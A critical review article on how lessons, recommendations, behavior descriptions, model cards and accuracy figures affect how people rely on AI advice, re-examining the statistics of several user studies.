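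The lessons also saved time. People who had taken them needed 5.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds for those with only the card, and were almost as fast as people working without the detector. Recommendations added 1.7 seconds.

### The exam trial

The exam questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Mozannar and colleagues chose 14 subjects: five where GPT-3.5 did much better than its average, five where it did much worse, and four in between. Participants saw GPT-3.5's answers, each with a one-sentence explanation. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so its weak subjects are only of historical interest, but the trial is still useful evidence on how people respond to lessons and recommendations.

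The lessons covered the seven regions with the highest expected gain, and participants answered 15 questions in each condition. The researchers left out the Domino lessons to save money.

| Condition | Accuracy | Reliance | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 72.9% ± 0.6 | | |
| Person alone | 52.8% ± 2.2 | | 30.6 |
| Together, card only | 75.0% ± 1.7 | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| Lessons | 74.4% ± 1.7 | 40.6% | 21.0 |
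| Lessons and recommendations | 73.7% ± 1.8 | 34.5% | 22.9 |
| Recommendations alone | 69.8% ± 1.8 | 34.2% | 29.5 |

GPT-3.5 helped people a great deal, but the lessons added no measurable benefit. The researchers suggest two reasons, one of which is the 20-point gap between the AI and people. A wide gap can still leave much to gain. If people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, people would be right and the AI wrong on about 14% of the exam questions, not much less than the 16% for traffic lights. But a rule gives the same advice for a whole subject, so it can help only where people do better than the AI on the subject as a whole.

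A rough calculation shows that such rules could add little. The card listed GPT-3.5's accuracy as 42% to 44% in its three weakest subjects, and people averaged 50% overall. If people also scored 50% in those three subjects, someone who always deferred to the AI would gain 6 to 8 points in each by ignoring it there, or about 1.5 points over all 14 subjects. The trial could not have detected such a small gain, because the standard error of the difference between the lessons and the card alone was 2.4 points. Rules that recommend using the AI could add more, but only for people who ignore it in its strong subjects. Participants with only the card can't have done this very often, because they already scored slightly higher than the AI.

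The other reason is that GPT-3.5's explanations often revealed its uncertainty. In their conference talk, Mozannar and colleagues quoted one that began "The answer cannot be provided with the given information". A warning about the question at hand is more useful than a rule about its subject. This reason is plausible, but the researchers did not report how common such statements were or test anyone without the explanations. The card could also account for the result, since it had already given people the accuracy figures for most of the subjects in the lessons.

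Stringham and colleagues suspect that the earlier lack of benefit came from inaccurate region descriptions and from measuring team accuracy. They found a benefit when they later asked people to predict the AI's failures instead.

The trials also don't clearly show that lessons help with images but not with exam questions. The effect was 5.4 points in the image trial and −0.6 in the exam trial. The difference of 6 points has a standard error of about 3.1, so it is borderline statistically significant.

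### When recommendations do harm

People who received recommendations without lessons scored 5.2 points lower on the exam questions than people with only the card. Mozannar and colleagues call this drop weakly significant, but its corrected p-value is 0.101, about twice the usual 0.05 threshold. *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, an MIT News article from the lead author's university, presented the drop as a general finding that recommendations without training make people perform worse, although the same kind of help was associated with a gain of 4.2 points on traffic lights.

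The two effects differ by 9.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.4, so recommendations probably did work differently in the two tasks. Mozannar told MIT News that recommendations alone seem to confuse people and that people "don't like being told what to do". If that is the reason, recommendations should have worked badly on traffic lights as well.

How much accuracy people lose by following bad advice may be a better explanation. A driver who wrongly ignores the detector still has about a 79% chance of being right, but someone who wrongly ignores GPT-3.5 must rely on their own knowledge, which is enough for only about half the questions. The response times fit this explanation. People with recommendations alone took 29.5 seconds per question, almost as long as people without the AI, so they may have been working out more of the answers themselves. People who took the lessons first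 were much faster, and their scores were only slightly lower with recommendations than without.

Both trials tested people soon after the lessons, which favors teaching over recommendations. Users may forget a lesson within weeks, but a recommendation stays on the screen. The developer can also revise it whenever the model changes. The researchers told MIT News that they want to study long-term effects in larger trials.

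## Written descriptions of AI behavior and their measured effect

Unlike IntegrAI's rules, a behavior description covers only how the AI performs on some kind of case and leaves the decision to the user. A person who has studied the AI usually writes it.

Cabrera and colleagues introduced the term "behavior descriptions" in their 2023 paper. A behavior description can give an accuracy figure, a common pattern of output or a possible failure, as long as it concerns a particular subgroup of cases. Their example for a spam filter is "our system incorrectly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time". The developer of a captioning system might tell users that it often describes mountain climbing as skiing. A description can also cover a strength, such as a kind of case where the AI does much better than people.

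### Who writes the descriptions

A neural network learns its behavior from data, so its developers have to test it to find out how it behaves. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a process in which data scientists gradually build a mental model of the AI.

Once someone has chosen a subgroup of cases, it is easy to calculate the model's accuracy on it for a description. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets a developer select test cases that share a property and see the model's accuracy on them. In the paper's illustration, a developer finds that a model for telling cats from dogs does worse on dogs with pointy ears, which can be explained to users in one sentence.

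Choosing the subgroups is harder. *Zeno* reports interviews with 18 people who work on machine learning systems. Eleven made up their own inputs to look for failures, and ten built test sets to check how common a suspected failure was. Eight did no analysis of this kind, but all of them wanted to test in more detail. Fourteen said they had difficulty explaining a model's performance to managers and other colleagues, so what engineers learn about a model may not reach its users.

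Some teams also depend on models that other companies build and update. One team had to move its speech transcription from Google to Amazon because its product needed filler words such as "um", and Google's model no longer picked them up after an update. A team in this position would have to write its own descriptions and could not control when the model changes.

Users also notice failures. Twelve of the 18 worked in teams where customer service staff passed users' complaints to the engineers. Most complaints described a single case or were very broad, and the engineers found them hard to reproduce. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) presents Deblinder, a tool that groups hundreds or thousands of written reports so developers can check whether they reflect a systematic failure. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that users could also vote on such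 reports, and that software could turn the results into up-to-date descriptions of the AI's behavior.

### Actionable, simple and significant

Cabrera and colleagues argue that a good description is actionable, simple and significant.

An actionable description helps users decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead. For example, if someone identifying a woodpecker reads that "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time," they have a reason to doubt the AI's answer and one likely alternative. General warnings don't help with either decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice.

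A simple description is short and easy to remember, such as "reviews with fewer than 50 words". Some of the evidence that descriptions should be simple comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Participants inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with an AI named Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, so their pay depended on learning when Marvin failed.

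Workers earned more when Marvin, the AI, failed on a single combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. For one worker, Marvin failed on all small circles. The worker learned to distrust small red circles but lost money on small blue ones, and made most of their wrong decisions before round 45. With a written description, this worker could have known the whole pattern from the start.

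Bansal and colleagues also found that people learn an AI's failures better when the AI fails on every case in a group. A clear description can't help much with a group where the AI is right two times in five, because users still can't tell which answers to reject.

A description is significant if it covers a failure that is common or has serious consequences. People who see warnings constantly begin to ignore them, so developers have to leave most failures out. A model's failure to detect collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain would be worth describing even if such patients were rare, whereas run-on sentences in captions would be worth describing only if they were common.

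### Three tasks and a mock AI

Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions of AI behavior on 225 crowdworkers, assigning 25 to each combination of three tasks and three conditions. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and the third saw both the answers and the descriptions. Everyone read an introduction with labeled examples and then judged 30 cases.

In one task, participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews came from the same collection that Lai and colleagues used in their earlier tutorials. In the other tasks, participants classified satellite images into ten kinds of scene or birds into ten species.

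The AI was a mock-up whose accuracy the researchers fixed in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 cases drawn from the whole dataset, on 2 of 5 cases in one weak group, and on 1 of 5 in another.

| Task | Group where the AI was right on 2 of 5 | Group where the AI was right on 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
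| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The researchers chose the review groups from research on common failures of language models, the satellite groups from errors reported in an earlier paper on those images, and the bird groups because the species look alike.

In the third condition, each of the ten cases from the weak groups came with a description, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The other 20 cases had none. Participants therefore didn't have to remember the descriptions or recognize when one applied.

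The AI was right on 22 of the 30 cases, or 73.3%, but the researchers told everyone who used it that it was 90% accurate. They wanted to imitate an AI good enough that people would choose to work with it. Each person saw ten cases of the kind the AI was weak on, so actual 90% accuracy would have required 120 ordinary cases and made the task far too long.

The researchers argue that the false figure should not affect the comparison between the two AI groups, since both received it. But only one group also saw figures that contradicted it, so the descriptions may have helped partly by correcting a false impression that the experiment had created.

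### Overall accuracy

The researchers excluded 13 people who failed an attention check and three whose accuracy was below 10%. Their statistical tests imply that each task had 67 to 70 people left, or about 23 per group.

| Task | Gain from AI with descriptions over no AI (95% interval) | Significant gain over AI alone? | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 6 to 22 points | No | No |
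| Satellite images | Not significant | No | No |
| Birds | 0 to 16 points | No | Yes |

On hotel reviews, people without the AI were right 56% of the time. The midpoint of the interval is a 14-point gain, which would put people given the descriptions at about 70%. They would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

On satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without help, so an AI with an accuracy of 73.3% had little to offer them.

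The result for birds was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). People with descriptions reached complementarity, but this was easier with an AI that was right on 73.3% of cases than it would have been with one that was right on 90%.

Comparing the two groups that had the AI, one with descriptions and one without, isolates the effect of the descriptions. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task. On reviews and birds, people with the AI did significantly better than people working alone only when they also had the descriptions. As with the IntegrAI and Domino lessons, this does not show that the descriptions improved accuracy.

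Blanchard and colleagues overstate the study's results when they say it showed people verifying errors better and relying on the AI more appropriately across three domains. The experiment did not measure whether people checked the AI's answers, and the descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy on satellite images.

The descriptions may still have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Judging by the intervals for reviews and birds, two groups had to differ by about 8 points, or between two and three of the 30 cases, for the difference to be significant. Even if descriptions raised accuracy on the five woodpecker images by 40 points, overall accuracy would rise by less than 7 points. If the true overall gain is 4 points, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 125 people per group.

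### Correcting the failures that users know about

The researchers expected descriptions to work by helping people override the AI in its weak groups. Across the three tasks, this clearly happened in only one of the six such groups, the woodpeckers.

People who worked alone could tell the two woodpeckers apart fairly well. Those who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did significantly worse, because they accepted its mistakes. Those who also saw descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the answers, but the descriptions mostly undid harm the AI had caused. The differences among the three conditions (p = 0.002) remained significant after a correction for testing six weak groups.

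The results for the other groups suggest two cases where a warning is not enough. On satellite images, people who had the AI without descriptions already noticed and corrected its errors, so the descriptions added little to what they could see for themselves. On the wrens, the conditions did not differ significantly. The AI was right on two of the five wren images, so its answers were a poor guide to which wren was pictured.

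Cabrera and colleagues think participants judging hotel reviews did not know what to do once they knew that the AI was probably wrong. If they ignored its answer, they had to judge the review themselves, and people were only slightly better than chance at that. There were only two possible answers, so they could have chosen the opposite of the AI's, but the descriptions did not suggest this.

### Relying more on the AI elsewhere

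People given descriptions seemed to rely more on the AI for the 20 ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. This surprised the researchers, who call it the more consistent of the two effects.

Improvement on ordinary reviews explains almost all of the gain on hotel reviews. Compared with no AI, the AI alone improved accuracy on ordinary reviews by 3 to 24 points, and the AI with descriptions improved it by 10 to 31 points. The midpoint of the second range is about 20 points. Ordinary reviews made up two thirds of the cases, so an improvement of that size adds nearly 14 points overall. That is about as much as the whole gain, so the weak groups can have contributed very little.

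The evidence that descriptions increased this reliance is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. On ordinary cases, both groups that had the AI did significantly better than people working alone in all three tasks, but the paper reports no significant difference between those two groups. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, they were about 7 points apart on reviews and 1 point apart on satellite images. The researchers also infer reliance mainly from accuracy, which is reasonable when an AI is right on 95% of cases, but a person can reach the same answer without using the AI.

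Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more reliable when its errors belong to a few well-defined groups. A simpler explanation is that people who are warned about weak cases can take the absence of a warning as a sign that the AI is probably right. In this experiment they would have been correct, because the AI made only one error in the 20 cases without descriptions. But an incomplete set of descriptions would mislead them.

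### Ratings and learning

After the 30 cases, both groups that used the AI rated how helpful it was, how likely they were to use it again, and how much they trusted it. The researchers had predicted that people given descriptions would rate the AI higher, but they found no significant difference on any question in any task. Most participants in both groups rated the AI favorably.

This may mildly reassure developers who worry that users will lose faith in a product after reading about its weaknesses, although a moderate drop could easily go undetected in groups of this size. The ratings were also a poor guide to how well people used the AI. People who followed its mistakes on woodpeckers didn't rate it significantly differently from people who had been warned by the descriptions.

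The researchers also looked at whether accuracy changed over the 30 cases. They had made no predictions about this, so the results are exploratory. People with descriptions improved significantly on reviews and birds, by about 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points per case, or roughly 18 and 9 points over the whole session.

On reviews, the two groups with the AI started at about the same accuracy, and the descriptions helped only later. On birds, people with descriptions did better throughout. On satellite images, they started well above people working alone but finished at about the same level. Descriptions may therefore be most useful to people new to a task, if they eventually learn the same things from experience.

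Cabrera and colleagues conclude that people learn faster with descriptions, but their two groups with the AI improved at a similar rate on birds, so only the reviews offer much support for this. The paper doesn't mention any feedback on whether answers were right, which leaves it unclear what people were learning from. Feedback may matter a good deal, since *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of 74 studies, found tentative evidence that human-AI teams did better in experiments that gave feedback.

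Some people worked out the AI's weaknesses without descriptions. One participant who saw only the AI's answers on birds noticed that it usually got the broad type right but could get the exact species wrong. This one observation covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers, and is arguably better than the two descriptions the researchers wrote.

### How far the results apply

The weak groups made up a third of the cases in the experiment. An AI with the same accuracy on each kind of case would be 90% accurate overall if the weak groups made up only about one case in 13. Correcting its failures in those groups would then raise overall accuracy less than a quarter as much as in the experiment.

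The software also showed each description in exactly the cases it applied to. This is realistic for reviews, because a program can count words and exclamation marks. For birds and satellite images, however, the correct answer determined whether a case belonged to a weak group, and a deployed system wouldn't have the correct answer. It would have to use the AI's answer instead, so it would also show the woodpecker description on pictures of other birds that the AI labeled as woodpeckers, and would show nothing when the AI labeled a woodpecker as some other bird.

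The participants were crowdworkers who knew little about the tasks and had nothing at stake beyond a payment of $2. Cabrera and colleagues think doctors or lawyers might notice more failures unaided, pay less attention to descriptions, or act more cautiously when errors have serious consequences. They tested only one kind of description, which stated the AI's accuracy on a group of cases it handled poorly. Later experiments tried other kinds. For example, *Beyond Predictions* (2025) tested descriptions of the AI's accuracy on similar cases. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (2025), Rieger, Schindler and colleagues found that explaining the AI's weaknesses helped people operating a changing system.

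## Model cards, local accuracy figures and shown mistakes

Cabrera and colleagues described a few hand-picked groups of inputs on which the AI did poorly. Other researchers have given users a single figure for the AI's overall accuracy, an accuracy figure with every answer, a document to read before starting the task, or practice at finding the AI's mistakes.

### Accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* tests an accuracy figure that changes from case to case. Participants read facts about a person from US census data, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and decided whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, also made a prediction and was right 80% of the time.

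The researchers trained a second model on the first one's mistakes:

1. They labeled each person in the training data by whether the random forest had predicted that person's income correctly.
2. Only about 10% of these predictions were wrong, so they balanced the data to contain as many wrong predictions as right ones.
3. They trained a single decision tree to tell the two apart. The tree sorts people by a series of questions about their attributes.
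4. They treated everyone who ended up on the same branch as "similar individuals" and calculated how often the random forest was right about them.

A participant might then read that the AI's overall accuracy was 80% and its accuracy for similar individuals was 82.5%.

Each branch is a list of conditions, so the software could have described it in words. The researchers showed only the accuracy figure because they thought the full tree would overwhelm people; it had 517 nodes, which implies about 259 groups. Participants therefore got a warning about the case in front of them but learned no failure pattern that they could use without the display.

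The tree was also poor at predicting the AI's errors. It distinguished right predictions from wrong ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing on balanced data. One likely reason is that the researchers trained the tree on data already used to train the random forest. Training it on the forest's mistakes about new people might have made it more accurate.

The experiment had 272 participants in five groups. After ten practice cases, everyone judged 40 people to earn a bonus and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40. The researchers chose the cases so that local accuracy was below 80% for half of the AI's errors, which was a useful warning, and misleadingly high for the other half. They matched the AI's confidence scores in the same way.

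The last three columns of the table give the odds that people agreed with the AI, divided by the same odds in the group that saw only its prediction. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| What people saw | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
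| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and local accuracy | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall accuracy figure seems to have made people agree with the AI slightly more whether it was right or wrong, although only the increase for right answers was statistically significant. People who saw local accuracy accepted more of the AI's right answers. They also rejected more of the errors shown with a low figure, but accepted more of those shown with a high one. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so the benefit came mostly from accepting right answers, though a better tree would mislead people less often.

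The gain in accuracy is less certain than the change in behavior. People shown local accuracy did significantly better only when compared with people who had no AI, and the researchers recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding local accuracy raised the share of correct decisions by 2.5 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. People shown confidence scores did at least as well, and the random forest produces those scores without a second model.

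The table shows how trust changed, measured by how often people followed the AI. Participants' own ratings of their trust in the AI and their understanding of it did not differ significantly between groups.

In an experiment with 120 people, *Complementing explanations with uncertainty, and self-confidence in human-AI collaboration* (2025) added another local figure to a model's predictions, the recall rate for each possible answer. For the traffic-light detector, recall would be the share of images with a light in which the detector finds one. That is less useful to a driver than knowing how often the detector is right when it answers "no light".

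### Reading about an AI or practicing with it

A model card is a document accompanying a model that describes what the model is for, how it works and how well it performs. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Every group in the traffic-light and exam trials read a similar card, so those trials could not show the card's effect.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared a model card with practice. Sixty people from a university played a computer game in which each flew one aircraft and an AI agent flew another. In each four-minute round, the team had to identify the hostile targets on a map and the weapons those targets had. Identifying a weapon meant flying into its range. The agent's aircraft withstood damage better than the player's, so players had good reason to send the agent to identify weapons.

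Twenty people read a six-page card about the agent's strengths, weaknesses and decision rules. Another 20 played a practice round with the agent, and the rest learned only how to give it orders. Everyone then played four rounds and took a three-question quiz on what the agent would do in particular situations.

| | Model card | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
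| Standard deviation | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz answers correct, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

Neither the scores nor the quiz results differed significantly between groups. The groups were so small and the scores so variable that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 200 points or more, roughly 15% of the average score. A three-question quiz is also a crude measure of a mental model.

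The card and the practice round did change how people used the agent. The groups given them ordered it to identify weapons more often than the untrained group did, mainly in the first two rounds. The untrained players began to do the same later, so the main benefit of training was learning the strategy sooner.

Many card readers took the strategy too far and left all the dangerous work to the agent. This kept their own aircraft safe and typically earned about 1,300 points, but the agent could not identify every weapon alone in the time available, so these teams missed the bonus for finishing early. The best players took some risks themselves and earned both bonuses. The card correctly described an advantage of the agent, but readers still had to work out how much to rely on the agent.

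People who had practiced with the agent were more willing to let it set its own priorities. Six players without that practice said they avoided the automatic mode because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment during a scored round.

People who read the card did not always know what was in it. One quiz question asked whether the agent would favor an area with six more targets than the others, when the agent's rule required at least seven more. 45% of the card readers got this right, compared with 47% of those who had practiced and 30% of the untrained group. Most players said the formulas for the agent's priorities were too complex to be useful during the game. Eight card readers needed a round or two before they could use the card's information.

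Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and time to experiment. This is sensible, but they did not test the combination. Their players were also mostly regular gamers, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to the aircrews the researchers have in mind.

Telling users how an AI works may also have drawbacks. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) showed each of 48 people one of two videos about a writing assistant. One video explained how to use it, and the other also explained how it generated its suggestions. Participants then wrote a cover letter with the assistant, which the researchers had altered so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

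People who saw the longer video understood the assistant better but accepted more of its faulty suggestions, and their letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The evidence for this is weak. Only 42% of the longer-video group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but the study may have been too small to detect one. In their pilot with eight people, the group with the shorter explanation accepted more faulty suggestions. Still, the extra five minutes of the longer video explained how the assistant worked, which didn't help viewers decide which suggestions to check.

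The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to explain the systems' limitations in instructions for the organizations that deploy them. The instructions must cover the expected accuracy, known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. An employer could receive these instructions without the recruiter who uses the system ever reading them.

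### Practice at finding mistakes

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people look for an AI's mistakes themselves. The 234 crowdworkers had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes, as in the tutorials by Lai and colleagues. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with the most influential words highlighted, and then made a final decision. They judged two batches of ten reviews, and the AI was right on eight in each.

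Between the batches, three of the four groups did an exercise the researchers call debugging. For each of eight reviews, participants decided whether the AI was right and corrected any misleading highlights. They then learned whether the AI had been right and which corrections they had missed. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

The researchers expected the exercise to make people better at judging when to use the AI. In the three groups that did it, the averages moved the other way:

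| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The second row shows that people became less willing to take good advice. The exercise also didn't teach them to resist bad advice, since the figure in the third row didn't rise.

The choice of reviews risked making people rely too little on the AI. The AI was wrong on four of the eight reviews in the exercise but only two of the ten in each batch. Someone who took the exercise as typical would conclude that the AI was right half the time. If they thought they could get 65% right alone, they would have good reason to ignore it, even though accepting all its answers would have given them 80%.

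It is less clear that people reasoned this way. Before the exercise, they estimated that the AI had been right on only about six of the ten reviews, and their estimates hardly changed afterward. The change in reliance did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that had no exercise. People spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so tiredness may explain part of the decline in reliance.

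He and colleagues also varied the order of the eight reviews. In the group that started with the AI's worst cases, the share of people's wrong answers that they corrected with the AI's help fell from 43% to 29%. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid giving users a bad first impression, but the differences between the orders were not statistically significant. The advice is still plausible, because *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) cites controlled studies in which early cues had a lasting influence on people's mental models and reliance.

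Another limitation of the exercise was that the AI's mistakes probably followed no pattern, because the researchers decided at random whether its advice would be right. Participants could learn that the AI makes mistakes, which most of them already believed, but not which reviews to be suspicious of.

Teaching examples that do follow a pattern carry the same risk, because a set chosen to show failures contains a higher share of them than users will see in their work. Developers could tell users how common each kind of failure is, or add cases where the AI does well, such as the contrasting questions in the 2021 teaching study.

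### Stating how accurate the AI is overall

The simplest thing to tell users is how often the AI is right. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s. In each episode, three contestants claim to be the same person, and two are lying. The 545 participants each read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. A random guess would be right one time in three.

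Participants then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or switch. The guesses came from GPT-4, which was right on 56% of the researchers' 132 transcripts. The researchers chose which guesses to show, creating three advisers that were right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. Half of the participants learned their adviser's accuracy before deciding.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, disclosed |
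|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

People who did not know the accuracy relied on all three advisers about equally. On average, they expected the AI to be right on three of the five transcripts. Telling people the accuracy reduced their reliance on the two weaker advisers, which were less accurate than expected, but made no clear difference for the adviser that met their expectations. This suggests that an overall accuracy figure is most useful when it corrects a false belief.

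The researchers also conclude that disclosing an adviser's accuracy protects people from a bad one. When the adviser was 20% accurate, people who did not know its accuracy ended up 5 points below their own first guesses, a significant drop, while those who knew it showed no drop. But both groups finished at about the same accuracy. The figures imply that first guesses were right about 31% of the time in the group that didn't know the adviser's accuracy and 25% of the time in the group that did. That difference must be due to chance, because nobody had yet heard about the AI.

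Participants who knew their adviser's accuracy could still have used the information much better. Anyone who took all of the 60% adviser's guesses would have been right 60% of the time, but the informed group's final answers were right 46% of the time. One reason may be that participants overestimated their own accuracy. On average they put their chance of being right at about 60%, but only about 37% of first guesses on these transcripts were correct.

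The disclosed figure was also better than what users normally get, because it was the AI's accuracy on exactly the five transcripts participants were judging. A developer usually has only a figure from earlier tests, and some products may lack even that. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites a review of dermatology apps with AI features, which found limited validation and inconsistent information about the evidence behind the apps.

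A low accuracy figure does not always make people more careful. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes earlier research in which stating any accuracy increased people's reliance on an AI, even when the figure was 50% on a task with two possible answers. People may take any stated figure as a sign of quality, or may not realize that guessing would also achieve 50%. The 20% figure in the lie-detection experiment was more obviously low.

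### Guidance on who is good at what

A developer can tell users what people and the AI are each good at, instead of describing only the AI. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) call this capability-focused guidance. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, they tested whether it helps people who also see how uncertain the AI is about each case.

Showing the AI's uncertainty without the guidance did not improve team performance or people's mental models, compared with showing only the AI's recommendations. Adding the guidance made people significantly better at keeping their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Overall performance also improved "to some extent". An uncertainty display shows that the AI may be wrong but not whether a person would do better, which the guidance addresses. Schäfer and colleagues tested the guidance only alongside the uncertainty display, so their result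 does not show whether it would work alone.

Simply making users more cautious has worked less well. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities with advice from a language model. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words the model was uncertain about, and giving advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance (accepting bad advice) in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance (telling good advice from bad).

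### Comparing the formats

A warning has to apply to the case at hand, reach users when they can act on it, and make clear what they should do. Model cards, local accuracy figures and shown mistakes each fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

| Format | How specific | When it arrives | What users have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | A group of similar cases | With each answer | Compare the figure with their own chance of being right |
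| Model card | Named strengths and weaknesses, if the card includes them | Before the work | Remember the card and notice when it applies |
| Practice with the AI | Whatever happens to come up | Before the work | Infer the AI's habits from a few cases |
| Shown mistakes | Individual cases | Before the work | Find the pattern and judge how common it is |
| Overall accuracy | The AI as a whole | Usually before the work | Compare the figure with their own average accuracy |

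Local accuracy figures are the most promising option for routine work, because users don't have to remember the AI's weaknesses or recognize when one applies. They suit census records well, since a program can read every attribute and assign each new person to a group. For photographs or free text, a developer would need embeddings or labels to decide which cases are similar, and the figures would be only as good as that grouping. When a confidence score already separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, local figures may add little.

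A model card is more useful for decisions made in advance, such as which tasks to give the AI. In the flying game, one fact about the aircraft's resistance to damage changed how people divided the work from the first round, but formulas that nobody could apply during play didn't help most readers. For someone who makes a decision every few seconds, a card that lists a few recognizable weaknesses is probably better than a complete one.

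These comparisons come mostly from crowdworkers and university volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. A clinician who reads hundreds of scans a month might not need a local accuracy figure, or might know enough about their own accuracy to use one better.

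## Whether language models have failure patterns that can be found

The developer of a traffic-light detector can collect road images, label them with the right answers and search for groups of images on which the detector does badly. That search is much harder for a general-purpose language model, because people use it for almost any task.

The share of a language model's errors that a pattern covers depends on which cases the developer tests, and no set of cases represents what every user will ask. A pattern that covers 15% of the model's errors on exam questions might cover none of the errors it makes when a lawyer uses it to draft contracts.

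Errors are also harder to define when answers are free text. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, looked for weaknesses in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on one group of requests about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and GPT-4 ranked low because voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

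Language-model judges can also be inaccurate. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, examined 630 records of attacks on AI agents. The success rate reported by a language-model judge differed from the rate in actual execution by 73 to 100 percentage points.

Finally, developers release new models often, so a search may finish only after users have moved on to the next version.

### Patterns in exam questions and school mathematics

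To make the problem manageable, Stringham and colleagues chose questions with fixed answers and existing labels. They grouped the questions by label and looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. Their main dataset was MathCAMPS, which has 4,900 problems for American pupils up to eighth grade. Each problem belongs to one of 49 school standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. They also used the mathematics and health questions from MMLU, labeled by subject.

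| Questions | Model | Groups that met the cutoff | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |
| MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 5 (all subjects) | 100% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% |

So these models had failure patterns. If the school standards have roughly equal numbers of problems, GPT-3.5's five groups contained about 10% of the problems but well over a third of its errors, and GPT-4o's one group contained about 2% of the problems but 11% of its errors.

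The result for MMLU mathematics is less useful than its coverage makes it look. Every subject met the cutoff, so the result shows only that GPT-3.5 was bad at these mathematics questions in general.

The researchers left out one MathCAMPS standard because accuracy on it was 0%, which would have skewed the analysis. A group of questions that a model always gets wrong should be the best one to teach users about. But a score of zero could come from a faulty answer key or grading program, so someone should check both before warning users about the group.

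Labels can reveal failure patterns but can't rule them out. In other parts of MMLU, GPT-3.5 had groups that met the cutoff in law, philosophy, physics and chemistry, but not in history or biology. Its history errors might still depend on something the subject labels don't record, such as whether a question asks for a date.

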